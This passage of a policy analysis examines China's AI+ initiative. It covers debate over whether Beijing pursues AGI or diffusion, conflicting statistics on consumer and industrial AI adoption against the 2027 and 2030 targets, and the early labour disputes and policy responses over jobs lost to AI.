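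Small models connect the two loops. A company can take an open model and train it further for one task, such as finding scratches on a part, which takes far less computation than training a frontier model. Luong concludes that US export controls may be aimed at the wrong target. They restrict the chips for training the largest models, but many factories need only a small model.

These loops could break for several reasons, the most basic being that data may never leave the factory. The cofounder of the AI company Z.ai wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data are "fragmented and scattered", and Trivium China says that companies have little incentive to share or sell them. If each factory keeps its records to itself, it may improve its own inspection system while the model developers learn nothing. But one company told Asia Society's contributor that it had free access to medical data covering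 about 300 million patients a year, which suggests that the state can pool data where it controls the institutions.

Even shared data may not be useful for other tasks. Pictures of scratched parts help a model find scratches, but they are unlikely to improve its reasoning or its ability to write software. The Guangdong case supports the claim that using an AI tool improves that tool, but it is much weaker evidence that use leads to general advances in AI.

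Chinese companies could also stop publishing their models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, notes that larger models cost more to train, which gives companies a reason to keep them closed and charge for them. She adds that powerful open models are riskier to release. In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, although heads of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society they had felt no government pressure to close theirs. Openness is also limited as a national advantage because foreigners can use the models too, as Airbnb does with Qwen in customer service.

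Finally, small models depend on large ones. Their developers start from a base model that was expensive to train, and often improve it with the output of an even larger model. If Chinese developers lost access to advanced chips abroad, the base models might stop improving, and eventually so would the small models built on them. The export controls that Luong considers poorly aimed at factories could therefore still affect them, but more slowly. Robots are more directly exposed. Asia Society finds that China's real constraint in robotics is software and training, which a shortage of computing power affects most.

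### Whether AGI is a goal

The dispute over China's priorities matters beyond China. In November 2024 the US-China Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to the introduction to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears the argument that the United States cannot slow down because China will not.

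Many analysts think that diffusion is China's real priority. Trivium China takes the absence of AGI from the 2025 Opinions at face value and describes China as racing against its own demographic and economic problems. Sheehan argues that China has limited money, chips, talent and official attention, and he expects AI+ to be the Party's largest effort to direct them in the coming years. Because AI+ directs them towards applications, he reasons that applications are probably what the Party wants most.

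Much of Chinese industry seems to have similar priorities. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and links with the physical world. It names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions who talk about AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Li Qiang before the 2025 Work Report, but the report still concentrated on applications. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* jokes that AI+ covers anything except AGI.

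Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, argues instead in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that AGI and diffusion are joint aims. He says that wide use brings the Party legitimacy and commercial value, while frontier research gives it control of the technology. His best evidence comes from local governments. In 2020 Beijing's city government helped found an institute for general AI to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city adopted measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai followed with its own AGI programme in April 2025.

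Johnson's national evidence is weaker. He treats a phrase about general AI models and theory in the 2017 plan as proof that these were a core research target. High Capacity, a newsletter by the China analyst Kyle Chan, quotes the same phrase as a single passing mention. Johnson also says the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a goal in the 2025 Opinions, because it asked for AI agents, scientific models and companies built around AI. None of these has to be AGI. If every use of a general model counts as AGI, almost any country with an AI policy is pursuing it.

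Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 literally means "general artificial intelligence". Luong says that official documents use it for AI with broad abilities, often for industrial uses, and do not equate it with human intelligence. Johnson also sometimes translates it as "general artificial intelligence", but treats it as equivalent to AGI. Luong's reading does not fit every case, because the Beijing institute's task refers to human abilities.

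CSET offers a stronger version of the view that China is pursuing both aims together. Its researchers say that China invests in several routes to AGI, including brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, describes work in that city as a possible "springboard" to AGI. Some leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most promising route. If they are right, a robot in a factory is both an application and an AGI experiment, and China has less need to choose between diffusion and the frontier. This is still a theory, and Chinese robot makers also have ordinary commercial reasons to put robots in factories.

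A third possibility is that the public emphasis on application hides a frontier programme. Sheehan attributes this suspicion to Julian Gewirtz, a China scholar and former White House official, and calls it a reasonable question that he does not rule out. Trivium China thinks it highly likely that China does frontier research for military purposes. Policy documents cannot settle the matter, since a government hiding such a programme would leave it out of them. Hardware is better evidence, because a large secret programme would have to compete with Chinese companies for the same scarce chips or use less efficient Chinese ones. A small programme is therefore plausible, while a very large one would be harder to hide, though not impossible.

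### What the official texts support

The 2025 Opinions fit the diffusion view best, but not perfectly. They don't mention AGI, but they do call for research into basic theory, new model architectures and very large computing clusters, none of which a factory needs to detect scratches on its products. These requests don't prove that China is racing to AGI, since large clusters can also run finished models for millions of users.

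Under the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government is to "explore" paths towards AGI but "fully implement" AI+. This wording suggests that Chinese leaders are interested in AGI but give application a higher priority. Luong's point about translation applies here too, although Xinhua, the state news agency, itself chose "artificial general intelligence" for the English version of the draft.

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he made four proposals, on openness, security, culture and global governance, and did not mention AGI in any of them. He said AI was "moving from the digital world into the physical world", called for "scenario-based application" and praised AI+. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, writes in Asia Society's report that Xi's emphasis on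 openness implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months at the frontier is decisive.

Other parts of the speech suggest that Xi takes very capable AI seriously. He asked how people are to "get along with thinking machines" and said that AI must always remain under human control. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS notes in DigiChina that the Chinese text refers to "loss of control" (失控), which was new for Xi when speaking specifically about AI. A leader can worry about such systems without racing to build them, especially when other countries are trying to. Xi also had good reason to talk about sharing with this audience, since he was offering AI training and cooperation to developing countries. In April 2025, he had urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, according to Johnson.

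Together, the texts indicate that application comes first in national policy and that AGI is a smaller aim, though one that has become more explicit since 2025. They do not show whether China would keep these priorities if it had more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China, United States and AI race* leaves open whether the focus on application is "by choice or by necessity". It appears to be at least partly a choice, since the NDRC was planning for AI across industry in 2016 and Shanghai was using "AI+" as a policy heading in 2019, before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022.

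How China allocates its new domestic chips should be better evidence than further speeches. Asia Society expects the government to work with Huawei, other chip designers and the manufacturer SMIC to allocate new production capacity. Sending most of the additional chips to cloud services for industry would support Trivium and Sheehan. Johnson's view would look stronger if the state reserved a large share for a few laboratories to train much bigger models.

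## How far AI has spread, and what it means for jobs

Progress towards the 70 and 90 percent targets is hard to judge because it is unclear what they are percentages of. CSET's translation, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), may also lead English readers to think there are two measures, because it uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030. The State Council used the same Chinese term (应用普及率) for both and applied it to new-generation smart devices, agents "and other applications" (等应用). Officials could therefore count people, devices, companies or tasks.

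Counting factories or processes can greatly change the measured rate of AI penetration. Suppose a city has 100 factories with 20 processes each, and 82 of the factories use AI in one process. Penetration is 82 percent by factory but 4.1 percent by process (82 out of 2,000).

The national targets depend just as much on what officials count. If they count people, 90 percent of the population is about 1.26 billion, but China has only about 1.1 billion internet users, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. If they count devices sold, the targets look much easier to meet. *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports that an NDRC official expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026. China could then get most of the way to 70 percent as people replaced their old phones, even if they never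 used the AI functions.

Agents are probably much further behind. The same official said that AI office agents received more than 20 million visits a month. Even if every visit came from a different person, that would be less than 3 percent of China's generative AI users, though the figure leaves out the many agents that do other work.

Local governments have copied the targets. In December 2025, Chongqing's city government promised more than 70 percent by 2026 and more than 80 percent by 2027, ahead of the national dates. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) added a target of more than 90 percent by 2030, again in almost the same words as the State Council.

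### How many people use AI

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, publishes the official count of people who use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The count covers anyone who has tried such a product in the previous six months, according to *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) from the market newsletter China Innovation Watch. The figures below come from the news site Huanqiu and two Xinhua articles, *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) and *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

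| Date | Users | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.6% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% |
| June 2026 | over 700 million | over 50% |

The Xinhua reporter Wang Sibei (2026) describes the latest figure as an estimate (据测算) in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*. CNNIC also found that 76.0 percent of users ask AI questions and 47.8 percent use it for pictures or video. China Innovation Watch gives the same two percentages from CNNIC's previous report, so CNNIC probably reused older survey data on how people use AI. Only 10.8 percent of users in that earlier report generated code.

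A private count supports the view that AI use is very common but often light. QuestMobile, a data company, counted 499 million monthly users of dedicated AI apps in May 2026, up 85.4 percent in a year, according to TechNode (2026). On average, each user opened the apps about 93 times a month and spent 183 minutes in them, or roughly two minutes per visit. The count leaves out AI built into phones and other apps.

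Microsoft's figures are far lower. The company estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI from anonymised data on its own products, then adjusts for its share of each country's devices. CSIS reports that in November 2025 Microsoft put China at 15.4 percent and the United States at 26.3 percent. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the US figure at 31.3 percent. China was not among the top 25 economies it listed, the lowest of which was Italy at 30.2 percent. By the second quarter the United States had reached 33.0 percent, according to IT Home's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

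Microsoft probably misses much of China's AI use. CSIS's figures imply a working-age population of about 977 million, so a rate below 30.2 percent would mean fewer than 295 million users. QuestMobile counted 382 million monthly users for Doubao alone, the most popular AI app in China. Some of them are outside the age range and some may have two phones, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) also gave DeepSeek 89 percent of the Chinese market, whereas QuestMobile counted almost three times as many users for Doubao as for DeepSeek. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China.

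It is unclear whether a larger share of people use AI in China or in the United States. China Innovation Watch concludes that China is behind, comparing CNNIC's 42.8 percent with 54.6 percent in an American survey from the St. Louis Federal Reserve. But the American figure is a share of working-age adults, while CNNIC's is a share of the whole population, including small children and the very old. If all 602 million Chinese users were of working age, they would make up about 62 percent of China's working-age population. The true share is lower than that, and could be above or below the American one.

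### How many companies use AI

AI+ is supposed to raise productivity mainly through companies, and here the official figures are harder to reconcile.

| Who gave the figure | Group | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, a market research company | Industrial firms | 2024 | 9.6% |
| IDC | Industrial firms | 2025 | 47.5% |
| *People's Daily* | Larger manufacturers | June 2026 | over 30% |
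| NDRC | "Key industries" | July 2026 | over 80% |

China Innovation Watch traces the first two figures to IDC's research on companies that use AI models and agents. The NDRC cited them at a briefing on 29 August 2025, three days after the government published the Opinions. The 2025 figure therefore cannot show any effect of the Opinions, and it covers the full year only if part of it was a forecast.

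More than 30 percent of larger manufacturers used AI by June 2026, according to *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (People's Daily, 2026). This figure is later and lower than IDC's. Manufacturers make up most of industry, and their use of AI is unlikely to have fallen by a third while the technology improved and the government promoted it. IDC and the newspaper's source probably asked different companies or counted different things as use.

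The NDRC's figure of more than 80 percent is the least informative. Zhu and Zhang report it without a definition, and so does Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), published on 1 December. It could mean that four-fifths of companies in certain industries use AI somewhere, or that four-fifths of those industries contain some users, in which case a single steelworks using AI would qualify the whole steel industry.

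For factories, "over 30 percent" seems the most useful of these numbers, because it at least refers to a clear group and date. It also fits the contrast behind Ding's "diffusion deficit", in which consumers adopt AI quickly and industrial companies more slowly. More than half of the population had tried generative AI by the time about a third of larger manufacturers used any AI.

A company that uses AI may not use it in production. China Innovation Watch breaks IDC's 2025 figure down into 33 percent for research and design, 32 percent for management and operations, and only 24 percent for production. The newsletter sees the higher figure for research and design as a strength, because gains there can build on one another. It could equally mean that companies started with the easiest work, since a design office can use a chatbot without changing any machinery.

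AI use has gone much further at the "lighthouse" factories that MIIT holds up as models, where it reached more than 70 percent of business scenarios in 2025. These factories are showcases, so the figure is little guide to AI use at an average supplier.

### Pilots and production

Yicai reported, without citing a source, that nearly half of AI+ scenarios are still pilots. Alongside this figure, it published remarks by Wei Liang, vice-president of a research academy under MIIT, who said that a valuable scenario must meet a real business need, suit current technology, and bring benefits that other companies can reproduce.

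The finding is compatible with very high penetration rates, because a penetration rate usually counts every company that has started using AI, whether or not it went on to use it in normal production. In the invented city, 41 of the 82 factories could be running only small trials, and the rate would still be 82 percent.

China Innovation Watch argues that Chinese industrial firms are moving from pilots to production "at a materially faster pace" than firms elsewhere. It compares IDC's figures with a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 88 percent of organisations used AI somewhere but only 23 percent were expanding their use of agents. The comparison is weak because IDC's 47.5 percent doesn't measure how many firms got past a trial. The Chinese pilot figure suggests that firms in China and elsewhere both have difficulty moving beyond trials.

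Survey results differ on whether China or the United States is ahead in adopting AI. CSIS cites a 2024 survey in which 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones, although a slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it. In a McKinsey survey from March 2025, the shares were almost equal, at 56 percent for Greater China and 57 percent for North America.

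None of these counts shows whether AI has raised total factor productivity. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, made this point in the Taipei Times when China had 515 million users, asking whether the boom was an economic revolution or "simply a chatbot craze". She noted that China has lacked a good general search engine, and free chatbots may be filling that gap. Hospitals, local governments and state-owned companies rushed to install DeepSeek in 2025, but some may have done so mainly to meet government performance indicators.

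The steel mill and asphalt plant described earlier report savings, but official media chose those cases because they went well. In McKinsey's global survey, only 6 percent of organisations attributed more than 5 percent of operating profit to AI. If Chinese companies are similar, a few could see large gains while national productivity barely changes.

### Will China meet the 2030 target?

A week after the government published the Opinions, Singer (2025) predicted in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* that the plan would fall short. He argued that Internet+ succeeded because the technology already worked and investors had money to expand it. Chinese start-ups' share of global AI equity funding rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, but venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, its lowest level in a decade.

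Singer also thinks AI needs more patient investors than delivery apps did. A hospital needs months or years of development to fit an AI system to its medical work, its existing software and the regulations. If nobody pays for that development, he expects most AI+ projects to stall before they solve the main problems. Like Sheehan, he doubts that local governments can afford to fund it instead.

His forecast partly concerns a target the State Council did not set. He describes it as putting AI applications across 90 percent of "wide swaths" of the economy, but the Opinions refer to devices, agents and other applications. China may well declare success under that wording, because officials have not defined the group they will count, the NDRC already reports more than 80 percent in key industries, and new phones increasingly come with AI.

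Singer's reading is more relevant to growth, and on that reading he looks closer to being right. About two-thirds of larger manufacturers were not using AI by June 2026, based on the *People's Daily* figure, and many of the rest were probably still testing it. His explanation has held up less well, because the state has since put much more money into AI than he expected. It is also too early to conclude that "most projects will stall", because half of the scenarios have already moved past the pilot stage and four years remain until the end of 2030.

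### The jobs clause and the first disputes

If AI spreads through companies, some workers will lose their jobs. The State Council acknowledged this in the Opinions and told officials to assess the employment risks of AI applications, steer resources towards uses that create more jobs, and "reduce the impact on employment". Unlike the policy on devices and agents, this instruction includes no numerical target, so officials can more easily show progress on adoption than on protecting jobs.

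In mid-2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city to restrict Apollo Go, a driverless taxi service run by the technology company Baidu, and their complaint spread quickly on social media. Ruby Scanlon, a researcher at the US think tank Center for a New American Security, writes in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) that the authorities then froze approvals for the company's new vehicles and its expansion into other cities for several months. An industry representative also told her that Meituan had limited its delivery vehicles under government pressure to protect its couriers.

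Courts have also limited dismissals. A company in Beijing replaced an employee named Liu with an automated system and dismissed them. In 2025 a court ruled that replacement by AI is not valid grounds for dismissal. The employer must first try to renegotiate the contract, retrain the worker or find them another post. Beijing's labour bureau published the ruling as a "model case", a guide for other courts and employers in similar disputes.

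The ruling protects people who already have jobs, but it does not require a company to replace someone who retires or to hire as many graduates as before. Employers who find dismissal difficult may hire fewer people instead, which would hurt young people looking for their first job rather than current staff.

Scanlon concludes that China's political system may be less able than many foreigners assume to spread AI when doing so is disruptive. Her cases show that officials will slow a particular service when it threatens a large and visible group of workers. They are weaker evidence of a general slowdown, because the freeze on Apollo Go lasted only months and the State Council issued its most ambitious AI+ document the following year.

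### Who is most at risk

Singer worries that if AI+ works, rapid diffusion could disrupt society faster than even an adaptive authoritarian government can manage. He is most concerned about graduates, since someone who starts a degree at 18 may find the whole field changed by 22. China's university entrance exam has long offered young people from any background a way to advance, so the government would face a new threat to stability if good science and engineering degrees stopped leading to jobs. He also says AI could create office jobs nobody can yet imagine, and that the government is already reforming university subjects.

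Youth unemployment was high before any such effect became clear. Scanlon reports that it reached a record 18.9 percent in August 2025 and was 16.9 percent in March 2026. The fall is weak evidence of improvement, because August comes just after students graduate. AI is not necessarily responsible for the high rates, since private companies were hiring less and the property market was in crisis. Hao Chen told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that nobody has credible estimates of how many jobs AI diffusion creates and destroys, in China or elsewhere.

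Chen doubts that a shrinking workforce will solve the problem by leaving AI to do the work of people who retire. He expects AI to affect administrators, analysts, customer service staff and junior professionals more than carpenters or electricians. China could then be short of workers in some trades while graduates compete for fewer office jobs.

When Chen discussed AI with local officials, they said very little about displaced workers. He attributes this partly to culture. Since the May Fourth Movement of 1919, which celebrated "Mr. Science", many Chinese officials have seen technology as progress in itself, so they look first at the new industries it will bring.

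China's household registration system (*hukou*) ties public services to a person's registered home. The rich cities that lead in AI depend on migrants to work in their factories and services, but most of these migrants are registered elsewhere, and local officials have no formal political responsibility for them. If a factory in Shenzhen replaces its migrant workers with robots, the city gains a more modern factory, but much of the burden may fall on the places the workers return to.

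Wuhan shows that officials can respond to workers when a complaint becomes public. Scanlon cites field experiments in which Chinese local governments answered 36 percent of citizens' queries, compared with 22 percent in the United States. Both accounts can be true if officials react to visible discontent but do little to prevent it. Migrants who lose their jobs one factory at a time and then leave are less likely to attract attention than a city's taxi drivers. The registration system explains less about graduates and office staff, whom Chen himself considers more exposed.

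### The government's response in 2026

In late January 2026 the labour ministry announced plans for a policy on AI and employment, meant to keep existing jobs, add new ones and improve job quality. Others have proposed more radical measures. Liu Qingfeng, a legislator who founded the AI company iFlytek, has called for special insurance for people who lose work to AI. In February Cai Fang, one of China's best-known labour economists, argued that AI would increasingly replace human work of every kind. He wants more social spending, subsidies for jobs such as the performing arts, and a study of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Scanlon takes this as a sign that officials expect a structural problem, but it is better evidence of what economists in China can openly propose than of what the government will pay for.

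Officials have so far been clearest about which jobs AI should take first. In July the NDRC said it would give priority to work that is dangerous, dirty, tiring or heavy (险脏累繁重). Later in the year Wang Ruomeng, the NDRC official who gave the 80 percent figure, named mining, work at height and disaster response, according to Xinhua's December report.

This order makes political sense because a robot that replaces a person in a mine can prevent deaths, and fewer people will object to it than to a driverless taxi. But the miners still need other work, and the policy does little for the office staff and graduates whom Chen and Singer worry about. AI is already reaching their work without a state project. 32.5 percent of generative AI users told CNNIC they use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or presentations.
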